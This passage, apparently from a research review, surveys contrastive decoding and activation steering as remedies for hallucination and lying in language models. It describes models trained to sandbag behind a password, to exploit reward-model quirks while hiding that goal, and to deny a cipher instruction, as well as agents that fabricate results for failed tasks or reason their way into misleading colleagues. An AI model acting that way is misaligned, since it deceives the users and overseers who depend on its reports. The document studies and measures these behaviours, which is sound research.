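Kadotani and colleagues also tested ICD on newer models, where it raised MC1 less. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from 2024, MC1 rose by 3.9 points, from 40.9 to 44.8. MC2 rose much more, from 59.9 to 79.0. Zhang and colleagues had found a 19.4-point rise in MC1 on Mistral-7B-Instruct, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the model. The results for these small models are therefore a poor guide to what ICD would do for the strongest models of 2026.

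Kadotani and colleagues argue that subtraction helps when a model fails to recall something it knows, but can't help when it lacks the knowledge. Their Japanese paper adds that looking up documents has the opposite strengths. This is plausible, and the trivia results support it. But they didn't sort their test questions by whether the model knew the answer, so they haven't shown it directly.

### Whether the subtraction targets false statements

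The strongest criticism of using contrast to suppress false statements comes from research on models that describe images. In July 2026, Bendre and colleagues reported that the subtraction in three popular methods barely distinguished false statements from true ones. Their work on captions also shows why those methods had seemed effective.

Most of the improvement from contrastive methods comes from the plausibility constraint. Researchers had usually compared these methods with random sampling, which sometimes picks the unlikely words that the constraint removes. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 31.2% of randomly sampled captions mentioned an object that wasn't in the picture. Adding only the constraint reduced this to 23.5%, but also subtracting a copy of the model given a noisy image raised the rate to 28.8%. Greedy decoding had the lowest rate, at 22.8%.

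Bendre and colleagues then looked at individual words and found that, for all three methods and all three models, the subtraction raised the scores of invented objects more often than it lowered them. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, for example, subtracting a copy given a misleading instruction raised the scores of 69% of the invented objects and 60% of the real ones.

This explanation doesn't carry over directly to ICD. Zhang and colleagues compared their method with greedy decoding, so the constraint can't have improved their results by making random sampling less random. They didn't use the constraint at all on TruthfulQA. Their anti-expert was also trained to state falsehoods, while the study behind this explanation used handicapped copies. That study's misleading-instruction method is also called ICD, for instruction contrastive decoding, but is unrelated to Zhang and colleagues' method.

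Their tests would still be useful for text, because Zhang and colleagues didn't check whether subtraction lowers the scores of false words more than those of true ones, or whether random noise of the same size would work as well. Their closest approximation to such a control was subtracting the pretrained model, which produced almost half of the gain in MC1 without any false data.

For text models, the closest parallel to these handicapped copies is *HICD* (Jiang, Ye and colleagues, 2025). They find the attention heads (the components that determine which earlier words the model draws on) that matter most for a task, and make those heads spread their attention evenly over all the earlier words. This produces a copy that uses its input poorly, without training an anti-expert on falsehoods. They then subtract the copy's predictions from the normal model's.

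This works well when the answer depends on text the model is given. With the original LLaMA-7B, accuracy at choosing the sentence that best continues a passage rose from 77.6% to 84.2%. On questions that came with a relevant fact, it rose from 51.4% to 55.8%. But on TruthfulQA, where the model has to supply the facts, the MC1 score of the pretrained Llama-2-7B fell from 28.5 to 24.0, although MC2 rose from 43.3 to 51.3. Jiang and colleagues think the errors they induce make a less useful contrast on factual questions. That makes sense, because a copy that overlooks the passage differs from the normal model in exactly the information the passage contains, and TruthfulQA questions come without a passage.

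## Steering a model away from lies told on instruction or under pressure

The TruthfulQA experiments did not pressure models to lie. Studies that instruct or pressure models to lie mostly apply contrast to activations instead of logits. They need only one model, because a model that lies when told to can supply both the honest and the dishonest activations.

### Making and using a steering vector

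Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues follow a typical procedure in *Can LLMs Lie?*:

1. They write pairs of prompts that differ in whether they ask for the truth. One prompt asks for a factual description of the capital of France, and its partner asks for a description that names Berlin as the capital.
2. They run the model on both prompts and record its activations at each layer.
3. They take the difference within each pair, then reduce the differences to one main direction per layer.
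4. While the model answers a new question, they add a multiple of this direction to its activations.

The simplest way to carry out the third step is to take an average:

$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(h_i^{\text{honest}} - h_i^{\text{lying}}\right), \qquad h' = h + \lambda v$$

Here $h$ stands for the activations at one layer, $n$ is the number of pairs and $\lambda$ is the strength. A negative $\lambda$ pushes the model towards lying. The formula uses the same kind of difference as DExperts, but the same model is the expert under one prompt and the anti-expert under the other.

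Logit subtraction has to run the anti-expert at every token, because the scores to subtract depend on the text so far. A steering vector is the same for every question, so researchers can compute it once and store it. Applying it adds almost no time. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, timed Llama-3.3-70B at 60.9 milliseconds per token without steering and 60.6 to 61.3 with it. ICD nearly doubled generation time.

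A steering vector summarises many unrelated questions, so it can't contain the answer to a new one. It only shifts the model from lying towards honesty, and the later layers must then supply the answer, such as "Canberra" for the capital of Australia, from what the model knows. Steering therefore can't help if the model doesn't know the answer. Subtracting the logits of a liar that does know it, by contrast, raises the score of "Canberra" directly.

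Steering should have an advantage when strong pressure to lie has made the true answer too unlikely to pass the plausibility constraint. Because steering acts before the model scores any tokens, it can make that answer likely again. But no constraint protects fluency, so steering too strongly produces gibberish.

### Lies told on instruction

Huan and colleagues mainly studied Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In one example, they told the model to lie about the capital of Australia and applied its output step to the intermediate layers to see which word each layer would predict. At the question mark that ended the prompt, the late layers already predicted "Canberra" with high probability. At the next few positions, which hold the formatting markers that come before every reply, they predicted false answers such as "Sydney" and "Perth". The model then answered "Melbourne".

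Tests on a larger set of questions were consistent with this account. When Huan and colleagues switched off parts of the early and middle layers at the formatting markers, the model went back to telling the truth. Doing the same while it was answering honestly had much less effect. These results agree with Campbell and colleagues' findings in Llama 2.

Huan and colleagues then built a steering vector from 200 pairs of prompts and applied it at six layers in the middle third of the model. When the model was told to lie, steering raised the share of honest answers from 20% to 60%, while steering in the opposite direction reduced it to zero. General ability fell slightly, with accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, dropping from 61.3% to 59.7%.

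Huan and colleagues reduced lying more completely by switching off some of the model's 1,024 attention heads. They searched for the head whose removal reduced lying most, then the best one to remove along with it, and so on. With 12 heads off, the model told to lie gave false answers about as often as it did when asked plainly. They call this second rate the hallucination rate.

A method that removes only lying should not bring the share of wrong answers below the hallucination rate, because a model unaffected by the instruction to lie still makes the mistakes it would have made without it. The hallucination rate was low in this experiment because Huan and colleagues used questions that the model got wrong less than 10% of the time when asked plainly and more than 90% of the time when told to lie. If they had used harder questions, which the model got wrong 45% of the time when asked plainly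 and 95% of the time when told to lie, removing every lie would still have left 45% of the answers wrong.

A method could go below the floor by also correcting honest mistakes, but switching off these heads did not. This may be because the activations behind honest mistakes were closer to those behind true answers than the activations behind lies were, so a push from lying towards truth-telling is unlikely to affect an honest mistake.

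The effect also carried over to longer answers. When told to make up an answer about Jeff Bezos, the model described him as a line cook from New Orleans. With 20 attention heads switched off, it described him as the founder of Amazon despite the instruction.

Results for particular kinds of lie are harder to interpret, because steering can change the type of lie a model tells without making it honest. Huan and colleagues reduced lies of omission, which leave out something important, from 96% to 13% of replies. But they built the steering vector by contrasting omissions with outright false claims, so steering away from omissions means steering towards false claims. They also reduced malicious lies from 56% to 5%, using a vector that contrasted them with white lies. In one example, the model was supposed to insult someone's burnt cake, and steering it away from malice made it call the cake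 divine. Adding the honesty vector produced a slightly more candid compliment.

### The salesperson's trade-off

Most lies have a purpose, so removing them can make a model worse at its task. Huan and colleagues tested this with a sales agent that knew a product's benefits and drawbacks. The buyer had heard a rumour about one drawback and asked about it over three rounds. One judge scored the agent's honesty by comparing its statements with the product facts. Another judge scored the product based on the agent's description alone.

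Huan and colleagues gave the sales agent 20 personalities, from one that would sell at all costs to one that valued long-term customers. The more honest sellers had lower sales scores. Steering towards honesty also tended to lower sales scores, but by less than changing the personality did. At moderate strengths, steered sellers had higher sales scores than sellers made equally honest by their prompts.

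In one conversation, the product was a bicycle helmet that caused severe allergic reactions in over 5% of users. The unsteered seller told a customer with sensitive skin that only a tiny fraction of cyclists had any problems. The steered seller disclosed the risk in its first answer and scored 7 out of 10 for honesty, compared with 4 for the unsteered seller. But it still made up details it didn't know. When the customer asked what the helmet was made of, it named two plastics that appear nowhere in the product facts.

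### When a model won't play the liar

Prompt-based contrast works only if the model will lie on request, and models trained to be safe may refuse. In *AntiPaSTO*, Clark (2026) found that prompts to be honest and to be dishonest shifted OLMo-3-7B-Think's answers to moral dilemmas by the same amount in the same direction. Clark's method instead trains small changes to the weights, using template sentences that differ only in the words "honest" and "dishonest". It requires two opposite settings of these changes to push the activations in opposite directions. On the same model, the two settings also moved the answers in opposite directions.

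Clark's method isn't very specific to honesty. On the much smaller Gemma-3-1B, it changed 30% of the answers to dilemmas involving honesty, but also 47% of the answers to control questions about topics like arithmetic and favourite colours. Adding a simple steering vector changed no answers in either group. Clark's method didn't work on Llama-3.1-8B even after extra tuning, although Huan and colleagues had success with simple vectors on that model.

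These results conflict less than they seem to, because the tests measure different things. Clark's dilemmas test judgments about what someone should do, for example whether a white lie is acceptable to avoid blame. A model can honestly answer that such a lie is acceptable.

### Lies under pressure

Ren and colleagues used MASK to test two ways to reduce lying in the chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B. In one, they instructed the model in an added system prompt to be honest and truthful, which raised the honesty score by 12.2 points for the 7B model and 8.8 for the 13B.

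The other remedy, low-rank representation adaptation (LoRRA), builds contrast into the weights. For each training text, the software computes the model's activations and adds the difference between the activations for honest and dishonest versions of the text. It then trains a LoRA add-on so that the model produces these shifted activations on its own. LoRRA raised the scores by 6.6 and 13.1 points. Averaged over the two models, adding one sentence to the prompt worked about as well as contrast, so such a sentence is a useful baseline for any steering method.

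Later work found that the choice of layers matters a great deal. Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025), in *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, compared steering at one layer with a smooth spread over many. The strength at layer $\ell$ follows a bell curve centred on the middle layer, $\mu$:

$$\alpha_\ell = e^{-(\ell-\mu)^2/2\sigma^2}$$

With a width $\sigma$ of 4, layers four places from the centre get 61% of the full strength, and layers eight places away get 14%.

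Spreading the steering across layers in a bell curve raised MASK honesty from 20.8% to 38.0% on Llama-3.1-8B. On two Qwen models, steering at a single layer lowered honesty from 27.0% to 24.4% and from 23.4% to 20.9%, while the bell curve raised it to 33.9% and 30.1%. Mistral-7B was the exception, with 40.7% for the best single layer and 32.9% for the bell curve. On the two models that Góral and colleagues studied further, the bell curve also beat three other ways of distributing the same total strength, as well as LoRRA. They chose their settings on a quarter of MASK but reported scores for the whole benchmark, so the gains may be slightly overstated.

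The largest published gains on MASK come from Herbster and colleagues. They built their vector from 50 scenarios in which a model had made a mistake, such as missing a security flaw during a code review, and the affected user asked about it. The honest and dishonest prompts differed only in their closing instruction, which was either to report the mistake or to deflect the question. Matching the prompts this way should cancel differences in topic and role.

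On Llama-3.3-70B, three ways of applying this vector raised the MASK score from 53.6% to 75.5%, 77.1% and 81.2%. On Qwen3.6-27B, they raised it from 63.2% to between 76.0% and 78.8%. Training on risky financial data had made one copy of the Llama model less honest, and the same vector raised that copy's score from 46.2% to as much as 79.4%.

The gains on Llama were largest where the prompt supplied the relevant fact or the fact was widely known, and smaller for fabricated statistics. One likely reason is that all the training scenarios stated the failure in the prompt, so the vector came from cases where the truth was easy to find. A model asked to make up a statistic may also be less able to recall the real figure. Herbster and colleagues didn't compare their MASK results with those from simply asking the model to be honest.

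All these vectors come from instructed dishonesty, but *The Point of No Return* (2026) describes a way to build one from deception that nobody requested. In one of its test settings, an investment adviser earns more commission from one option than another. The researchers find the sentence in which the model commits to the deceptive choice, compare the activations there with those from honest cases, and steer only selected attention heads.

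### Steering only some tokens

The usual method adds the same vector to every token, including tokens that show no sign of dishonesty. Herbster and colleagues tried to avoid this with two selective methods. They trained a classifier to separate honest activations from dishonest ones, which gives a direction and a boundary along it. The methods then steer only the tokens whose activations fall on the dishonest side.

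One method moves those tokens to a fixed target on the honest side. The other reflects them across the boundary, so the farther a token is on the dishonest side, the farther it moves. The table uses invented numbers to show how each method would move three tokens, with the boundary at 0 and higher numbers meaning more honest.

| Starting position | Same push for all (+3) | Move to target (4) | Mirror |
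|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| −0.5 | 2.5 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 5 | 2 | 2 |

In practice, the best settings were much stronger than this. The mirror method worked best at four times the strength of a true reflection. The target was 36 standard deviations above the average honest reply.

Selective steering didn't always protect the model's abilities. Llama-3.3-70B scored 82.2% on MMLU without steering. The mirror method lowered this by about 3 points, the uniform push by about 13 and the target method by about 16. Ordinary exam questions fell on the dishonest side of Llama's boundary or close to it, and the target method moved them all a long way. On Qwen, the target method lowered the score by only 0.6 points. It gave Llama its highest MASK score, 81.2%, but also the largest loss of general ability, while the mirror method reached 75.5% with a much smaller loss.

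### The same method applied to toxicity

Herbster and colleagues also tested their methods against toxicity, so the results for honesty and toxicity can be compared fairly directly. In each test, a system prompt told the model to behave badly, and a judge scored its replies from 0 to 100. The honesty test used 112 new scenarios about a model's own failures, and the toxicity test used 42 prompts that invited an abusive reply. For each method, the table shows how much of the gap it closed between the badly prompted model and a well-prompted one.

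| Model and method | Honesty gap closed | Toxicity gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, same push for all | 74% | 94% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, target | 77% | 91% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, mirror | 55% | 85% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, same push for all | 78% | 92% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, target | 56% | 101% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, mirror | 37% | 102% |

Toxicity was easier to remove than dishonesty in every case. As with logit subtraction, this is probably because an honest reply has to contain a particular fact. Missing knowledge can't explain the difference, since the honesty prompts told the model exactly what it had done wrong. The two scales measure different things, so the consistent direction of the difference matters more than the exact percentages.

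Most of the honesty gain came from steering the model while it read the prompt. Honesty rose from 24 to about 40 when Herbster and colleagues steered only the tokens that Llama wrote, and to between 62 and 77 when they also steered the prompt. Logit subtraction can't affect how the model reads the prompt, because it changes only the choice of the next word.

Steering may therefore work mainly by making a model pay less attention to the instruction to lie. Huan and colleagues' results are consistent with this. In their Llama model, information about the instruction to lie reached the formatting markers around layers 11 and 12, which are among the layers they steered. Whether steering works this way matters little in practice for lies told on instruction, because the user would want the model to ignore the instruction, but it matters more for lies told without one.

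Herbster and colleagues steered the impostors in Among Us, a game where impostors have to deceive the other players to win. Their opponents' win rate rose from 49% to 95% with the target method and to 80% with the mirror method. But a win rate doesn't show whether the impostors confessed, went quiet or played worse. The target method, unlike the mirror method, also damaged Llama's general ability.

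### Whether higher scores mean more true statements

A model may stop lying because it tells the truth, avoids the question or no longer has settled beliefs. The studies differ in which of these outcomes they count as success.

| Result | What the score rewards | Can evasion raise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Huan and colleagues, heads switched off | The correct answer | No |
| Ren and colleagues, both remedies | Not lying | Yes |
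| Herbster and colleagues, MASK | Apparently not lying | Yes |
| Herbster and colleagues, own scenarios | Disclosing a failure | Partly |
| Góral and colleagues, MASK | Apparently an explicitly honest statement | No |
| Clark, dilemmas | Choosing the honest action | Does not apply |

The Llama 2 results from Ren and colleagues are the least informative. Before any intervention, the 7B model was explicitly honest in 27.5% of examples and lied in 21.5%. In the other 51%, it evaded the question or had no stable belief. The honesty score counts these cases as honest, so the improvement could come entirely from the model evading more often.

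The MASK results from Herbster and colleagues have the same weakness. They describe their score as the fraction of honest answers, but it appears to count evasions as honest. Their baseline is 53.6%, and Ren and colleagues found that the same model didn't lie in 55.1% of examples but was explicitly honest in only 24.7%. Steering with the target method reduced lies by about 28 percentage points. The explicitly honest share could therefore be anywhere from about 25%, if all those lies became evasions, to about 52%, if they all became true statements.

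Steering could also raise the score by damaging the model's beliefs, if it stayed on during MASK's neutral questions. This is a concern for the target method, which lowered the model's MMLU score. It is less likely to explain the gain from the mirror method, which did little damage.

Herbster and colleagues' own scenarios provide better evidence that the steered models made true statements. Their judge gave non-committal answers 45 to 59 points, so a model that only became evasive could average at most 59. On Llama, the uniform push and the target method averaged 75 and 77, which requires a good deal of disclosure, while the mirror method averaged 62, only just above the limit for evasion. In a further test, a questioner asked about one hidden aspect of a failure in each of five turns, and the judge again looked for full disclosure. All three methods came close to the honestly prompted model.

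The results from Góral and colleagues are the best evidence on MASK itself. Their unsteered Llama-3.1-8B scored 20.8%. Ren and colleagues had found that model explicitly honest in 18.8% of examples and not lying in 76.5%, so the score almost certainly counts only explicit honesty. The baselines for the two Qwen models also fit this reading. A model can't raise this score by evading questions or losing its beliefs, so the rise to 38.0% after steering means that Llama stated what it believed more often, though still in a minority of cases.

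## Lies instilled by training and false reports by agents

When a prompt asks for a lie, researchers can build a contrast by running the same model with and without the request. If a model learned to lie during training, there may be no request to remove, because the model lies under an ordinary prompt and perhaps even under one that asks for honesty. If the honest and dishonest versions of the model tell the same lie, the difference between them doesn't include that lie, so subtracting the difference doesn't remove it.

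### Five settings in which Claude lies

In November 2025, Wang and colleagues compared ways of making models more honest in five settings. Two settings used Claude Sonnet 3.7 as Anthropic released it. The other three used versions of Claude with extra training to lie about something or hide it.

| Setting | What the model does | Evidence that it knows better |
|---|---|---|
| MASK | Makes false claims to suit a role in the prompt | Answers correctly when nobody pressures it |
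| Harmful intent | Picks the wrong option when the user mentions a harmful plan | Picks the right option when the question is neutral |
| Password (extra training) | Solves maths problems badly unless the prompt contains a password | Solves the same problems with the password |
| Secret instruction (extra training) | Denies knowing about an instruction written in a simple cipher | Obeys new instructions in the same cipher |
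| Hidden goal (extra training) | Denies having a goal that training gave it | Sometimes reveals the goal under unusual prompts |

The model with the hidden goal was first trained on invented documents about 52 quirks of reward models, the programs that score a model's replies during training. One quirk was giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even where it doesn't belong. The model then learned to exploit 47 of the quirks and to give other explanations for its behavior when asked.

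The evidence that the model knows the truth is strongest for the cipher, because a model can't follow an instruction it can't read. It is weakest for the hidden goal, where the model would need knowledge about itself. Wang and colleagues say they don't know how high an honesty score that model could reach. The harmful-intent setting is slightly artificial because Claude usually refuses such questions, so Wang and colleagues forced an answer by writing the opening bracket of its reply.

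They allowed no labelled examples from the test settings, so a method couldn't use the right answers to the maths problems, for instance, or the key to the cipher. They imposed this rule because honesty matters most where people can't check the answer. The rule also helps separate lies from knowledge gaps. None of the methods supplied the missing facts, so any additional true answers must have come from what the model already knew.

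### Honesty training did better than steering

Without any intervention, the models were honest 27% of the time, averaged over the five settings. The best single intervention was ordinary fine-tuning on about 10,000 system prompts that call for deception, paired with honest replies. In half of this data, a user asks the model whether it has deceptive goals, and it discloses what its instructions say. In the other half, it admits that its previous answer was a lie. This general honesty training raised the average to 52%, and adding a prompt that describes an "honest-only" mode raised it to 65%.

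The combination brought honesty to around 80% or higher on MASK, the harmful-intent questions and the secret instruction. On the password problems, it recovered 58% of the unlocked model's performance. The hidden goal was the hardest to elicit, with honesty training reaching 36% and prompting 10%.

Further training of any kind might weaken a habit of lying, so Wang and colleagues also tried training on computer code, ordinary instructions and web text. These controls are especially important for the harmful-intent questions, because the team had kept only questions that Claude got wrong under pressure. Its honesty therefore started at zero, and any change could only raise it. Honesty training clearly beat all the controls, so its content mattered. The MASK result is less impressive than the others because the training conversations resemble MASK's scenarios.

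Steering also raised honesty, but by less than either prompting or honesty training. Wang and colleagues made their steering vector from a single pair of replies to a question about whether the model had harmful goals, asked after a harmful system prompt. One reply admitted having such goals and the other denied it. They took the difference between the two replies' activations at the last token in a middle layer, and tried the vector at a few strengths.

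They warn against reading too much into this result, because steering might work better with more development and honesty may be an unusually difficult concept to steer. The MASK results support the warning, since one pair at one layer is a weak test of contrast. Herbster and colleagues used 50 scenarios, and Góral and colleagues made two Qwen models more honest only when they spread the steering over many layers.

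Wang and colleagues also tried adding random noise to the activations. The noise didn't improve honesty in four of the settings, but it worked extremely well on the password-locked model. An improvement from a steering vector in that setting therefore wouldn't show that the vector had anything to do with honesty. Perhaps the training to underperform was so fragile that any change to the activations could undo it.

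Wang and colleagues also sampled four answers to each question under their best honesty prompt and counted how often at least one was honest. In every setting except the secret instruction, this happened more often than the honesty-trained model gave an honest answer in one try. This is encouraging for contrast, because subtraction depends on the model being able to give the honest answer, and here it often could.

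### Honesty and lying leaked between personas

Wang and colleagues also tried to train a separate honest persona. They placed a special marker in the user's message and in the model's reply, and trained the model to be honest whenever the marker was present. They hoped this persona would have all of the ordinary assistant's knowledge but not its tendency to lie.

The two personas didn't stay separate. The model still sometimes lied in its honest mode, and the training also made the ordinary assistant more honest. Wang and colleagues tried to separate the personas, in one version by also training the ordinary assistant to lie, and in another by giving the honest persona a bizarre style, with formal third-person prose and drawings made of punctuation marks. Neither change helped, and no version clearly beat simply training the assistant to be honest.

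For anyone who only wants a more honest assistant, some of this leakage is welcome. For subtraction it is a problem, because contrast works with the difference between two personas. Let $d_h$ be the amount by which the honest persona's logit for the true answer exceeds its logit for the lie, and let $d_l$ be the same quantity for the lying persona, which will usually be negative. Suppose leakage moves each persona a fraction $\lambda$ of the way towards the other. The difference that remains is

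$$(1-2\lambda)(d_h - d_l)$$

If the honest persona favours the truth by 2 logits and the liar favours the lie by 2, the difference without leakage is 4. With $\lambda = 0.2$ it falls to 2.4. Making the subtraction two-thirds stronger would restore the effect, but with the usual side effects of greater strength. At $\lambda = 0.5$ the personas are identical, so the difference is zero. These numbers only illustrate the problem, because real leakage need not be equal in both directions and Wang and colleagues didn't measure it in logits.

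Leakage also makes it risky to train a lying persona into a model to subtract it later, because some of the lying could spread to the persona that users talk to. Keeping the liar in a separate copy of the model or a removable add-on avoids this. The methods that subtracted models trained on falsehoods already kept them separate in this way.

In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) trained an honest persona into a LoRA add-on. They keep it off while the main model answers, so it can't affect the answer, then switch it on to review what the model wrote. They tested it on a version of Llama-3.3-70B with a hidden goal like the one in Anthropic's setting. When asked to review its own answers, that model flagged none of the faulty ones. With the add-on, it flagged 96.6% of the faulty answers and passed 95.3% of the clean ones. An ordinary Llama reviewing the same answers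 flagged 46.1% of the faulty ones, so the persona was apparently using knowledge held inside the trained model.

Dietz and colleagues use a persona that reviews answers without changing them. Their results show that a model trained to deny something can still supply an honest counterpart, which could serve as the expert in a contrast, though they didn't test this.

There is also some evidence that a direction derived from a model's training data can reveal what the model learned. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) derived such a direction by comparing a model's activations on its training data with its activations on neutral data. They then trained an add-on that keeps the model's activations close to this direction while it answers general questions about itself. The method worked on all seven models with planted behaviours,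 including one trained to answer trivia questions wrongly. With a random direction, the models reported none of these behaviours. Steering with the same components, but no trained add-on, didn't reproduce the effect on the one dataset where they tried it. Wang and colleagues also found that training worked where steering did not, though Kutsyk and Zieliński aimed only to make models describe their behaviour.

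### Censored models, whose falsehoods researchers did not plant

Models that researchers train to lie may be easier to correct than models that learned to mislead in some other way. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) therefore studies open-weight models from Chinese developers. These models often make false claims or refuse to answer when asked about topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests or the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. They occasionally answer correctly, which is evidence that they have the correct information.

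The test had 90 questions on 12 topics. Casademunt and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, an uncensored model of similar ability, to collect more than 1,500 facts for checking the answers. Another model gave each answer an honesty score from 0 to 100 for accuracy and completeness, and recorded whether the answer contradicted any of the facts. Evasion lowers the honesty score, so a method can't score well just by making the model say less.

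The steering vector comes from 306 pairs in which the assistant makes the same statement and only the instruction differs. One instruction asks for accurate information and the other for false information. The table compares this vector with other methods on two Qwen models.

| Method | Qwen3-32B: honesty score | Qwen3-32B: answers with a false claim | Qwen3-VL-8B: honesty score | Qwen3-VL-8B: answers with a false claim |
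|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.8 | 36.6% | 17.2 | 45.4% |
| Prompt asking for honesty or accuracy | 52.3 | 35.2% | 19.8 | 36.2% |
| Steering | 59.5 | 24.8% | 25.9 | 46.4% |
| General honesty training | 52.0 | 32.9% | 40.2 | 37.0% |
| 16 truthful answers placed in the prompt | 66.1 | 20.7% | 25.8 | 48.4% |
| Completing a transcript | 62.9 | 16.9% | 34.8 | 29.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, for comparison | 94.0 | 3.9% | 94.0 | 3.9% |

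On the larger model, steering did better than both the prompt and honesty training and reduced false claims by about a third. On the smaller model, steering raised the score but did not reduce false claims. Refusals fell from 17.6% to 9.7%, and the answers included more of the true facts, so steering seems to have made the model say more about these topics without making it less likely to mislead. Honesty training worked much better on the smaller model. When Casademunt and colleagues pooled ten of its answers to each question, the answers contained 26% of the facts without help, 40% with steering and 73% after honesty training.

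Steering worked better in these results than in Anthropic's, and the choice of vector may be part of the reason. Casademunt and colleagues also tested a vector made from Wang and colleagues' single confession-and-denial pair on ten practice questions. It raised the honesty score about as much as their own vector did, but it didn't reduce the number of lies. A vector made from statements about the world may suit lies about the world better than one made from a confession about goals. If so, a single honesty direction is less likely to work for every kind of lie.

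The transcript method uses the prompt's wording to contrast an unwanted persona with its opposite, without any subtraction. It replaces the usual chat format with a document in which a "Chinese AI" dodges the question. A short analysis follows, according to which a more objective system would have answered differently. The text breaks off where an "Unbiased AI" is about to speak, and the model continues from there.

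This method also worked on much larger models. It raised the honesty score of DeepSeek-R1 from 15.3 to 82.6 and that of Qwen3.5-397B from 27.1 to 75.6. Placing truthful answers in the prompt raised the scores to 76.9 and 50.5, respectively. Because these models are so large, Casademunt and colleagues didn't steer them, so it isn't clear whether steering would work as well as prompting at that scale.

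Several of the successful methods probably worked by disrupting the habit of censorship rather than by encouraging honesty. Filling the prompt with random chat exchanges unrelated to truthfulness raised honesty noticeably. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a standard set of instructions and answers, did too, but not when DeepSeek had written the answers. Adding random noise to the activations helped very little, which suggests that steering worked because of its direction and not only because it disturbed the activations.

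Casademunt and colleagues favored questions that the model sometimes answered truthfully over questions that it always refused. This made the task easier for contrastive methods, because a true answer was often already likely. Still, no method removed false answers completely.

The two comparisons favour honesty training over steering for lies that come from training, though not in every model. Steering worked better than a simple honesty prompt on both Qwen models but worse than prompting on Claude. More elaborate prompts beat steering on Claude and Qwen3-32B, and they need no access to a model's activations. A carefully chosen prompt is therefore a tougher baseline for new contrastive methods than a plain request for honesty.

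### Agents that hide a failed task

An agent is a model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a file system or a web browser. When a tool breaks or a file is missing, the agent should say so, but some agents invent a result instead. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Before Agent Tells The Lie*, studied this behaviour in Qwen3-14B. They gave the agent five kinds of task that it could not properly complete, including one with a broken tool and one that required a missing file. They did not instruct it to deceive anyone.

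They collected 1,500 runs for training, half honest and half deceptive, and averaged the difference in activations between the two groups within each kind of task. They used only the steps before the agent either admitted the problem or started to cover it up. Their vector contrasts an agent that is about to be honest with the same agent when it is about to deceive, without prompting it to lie.

They also trained a detector on these early activations. Given one deceptive run and one honest run, it rated the deceptive one more suspicious about 89% of the time, and it did just as well without the last seven steps before the decision. At the first step, it was close to chance. The signs of deception seem to build up as the agent works on a task it can't finish.

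Li and colleagues then steered only the runs that the detector flagged. Across the 500 test runs, this raised the honest share from 50.0% to 71.6%.

| Run without steering | Flagged and steered | Honest afterwards | Deceptive afterwards | Invalid afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive (250) | 216 | 121 | 88 | 7 |
| Honest (250) | 48 | 35 | 13 | 0 |

The second row shows a risk of steering honest runs. Of the 48 that were steered, 35 stayed honest and 13 became deceptive. The overall result looks good partly because the detector left 202 honest runs unsteered, and partly because half of all the runs were deceptive to begin with.

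An agent in ordinary use would presumably deceive less often than that. If a share $p$ of its runs would be deceptive without steering, and the rates in the table stay the same, the change in the honest share is

$$\frac{121}{250}\,p \;-\; \frac{13}{250}\,(1-p)$$

With $p = 0.5$ this gives the reported gain of 21.6 percentage points. With $p = 0.1$ the gain is about 0.2 points, and with $p$ below roughly 9.7% steering would spoil more runs than it repaired. A stricter detector would move this break-even point by flagging fewer honest runs, but it would also miss more deceptive ones. Users should therefore know how often their agent deceives before they switch the method on.

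The vector also came from labelled examples of the same five kinds of task, an advantage that Wang and colleagues ruled out. The study covers a single model, and it doesn't show that a vector from these tasks would help with other kinds of task.

Li and colleagues caution that the labels, which describe what the agent did, don't establish its intent. In one kind of task, the agent finds a decoy file in place of the one it needs. An agent that reports the decoy's contents may be covering up the problem or may not have noticed it. The 121 corrected runs could include careless falsehoods as well as lies, which would be a good result for steering, but the labels don't distinguish the two.

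### Agents that argue away their doubts

Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026) show in *Trilemma* that a written record of an agent's reasoning often doesn't settle whether it lied. They simulated a company chat in which agents divide up work for their employees. Two employees, Alice and Carol, each have private reasons for avoiding their colleague Bob, and one of them has to join him on a task. Each has also written in a private message that she is badly underprepared for the task without Bob. Their agents can read these messages and have instructions to keep private matters private. When colleagues ask why an agent wants that task, it can refuse to explain, reveal the secret, give way or mislead.

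Across seven open-weight models, 135 agents tried to avoid Bob. None had been told to deceive, but 41 made false claims, such as saying that their employee was well suited to the other task. Another 66 misled their colleagues using only true statements, and 28 did neither.

Of the 41 agents that made false claims, 20 first acknowledged in their reasoning that the claim was false. But 18 of those 20 then argued the doubt away, and 12 of the 18 came to treat the claim itself as true. Carol's agent, for example, reasoned that calling her strong for the task would contradict her own assessment. It then played down the contradiction, concluded that the claim was "not a lie", and told the team that the task was a real fit for her.

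That agent's message misleads the colleagues who read it, but it is hard to say whether the agent lied. By MASK's standard it probably did, because if asked neutrally whether Carol was prepared for the task, it would presumably say she was not, which contradicts its public claim. However, a lie in the usual sense also requires the speaker to believe the statement is false when making it, and by then the agent had endorsed the claim in its reasoning. Taraz et al. accept that such reasoning weakens the case for calling it deception in the strict sense.

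The other 21 agents had read the message that contradicted their claim, but their reasoning never mentioned the conflict. Their claims could be careless falsehoods, or they could be lies that don't appear in the written reasoning, which is an incomplete record of how a model reaches its answer.

This makes it harder to choose an anti-expert. A steering vector built from instructed lies may mainly capture the effect of the instruction. An agent that has come to accept a false claim through its own reasoning may look much more like an honest agent by the time it posts, so the vector would have little effect. Steering might work better earlier, before the agent accepts the claim, and results from Li and colleagues' detector suggest that useful signals can appear several steps ahead. Subtraction would have no false words to remove from the posts of the 66 agents that misled with true statements.

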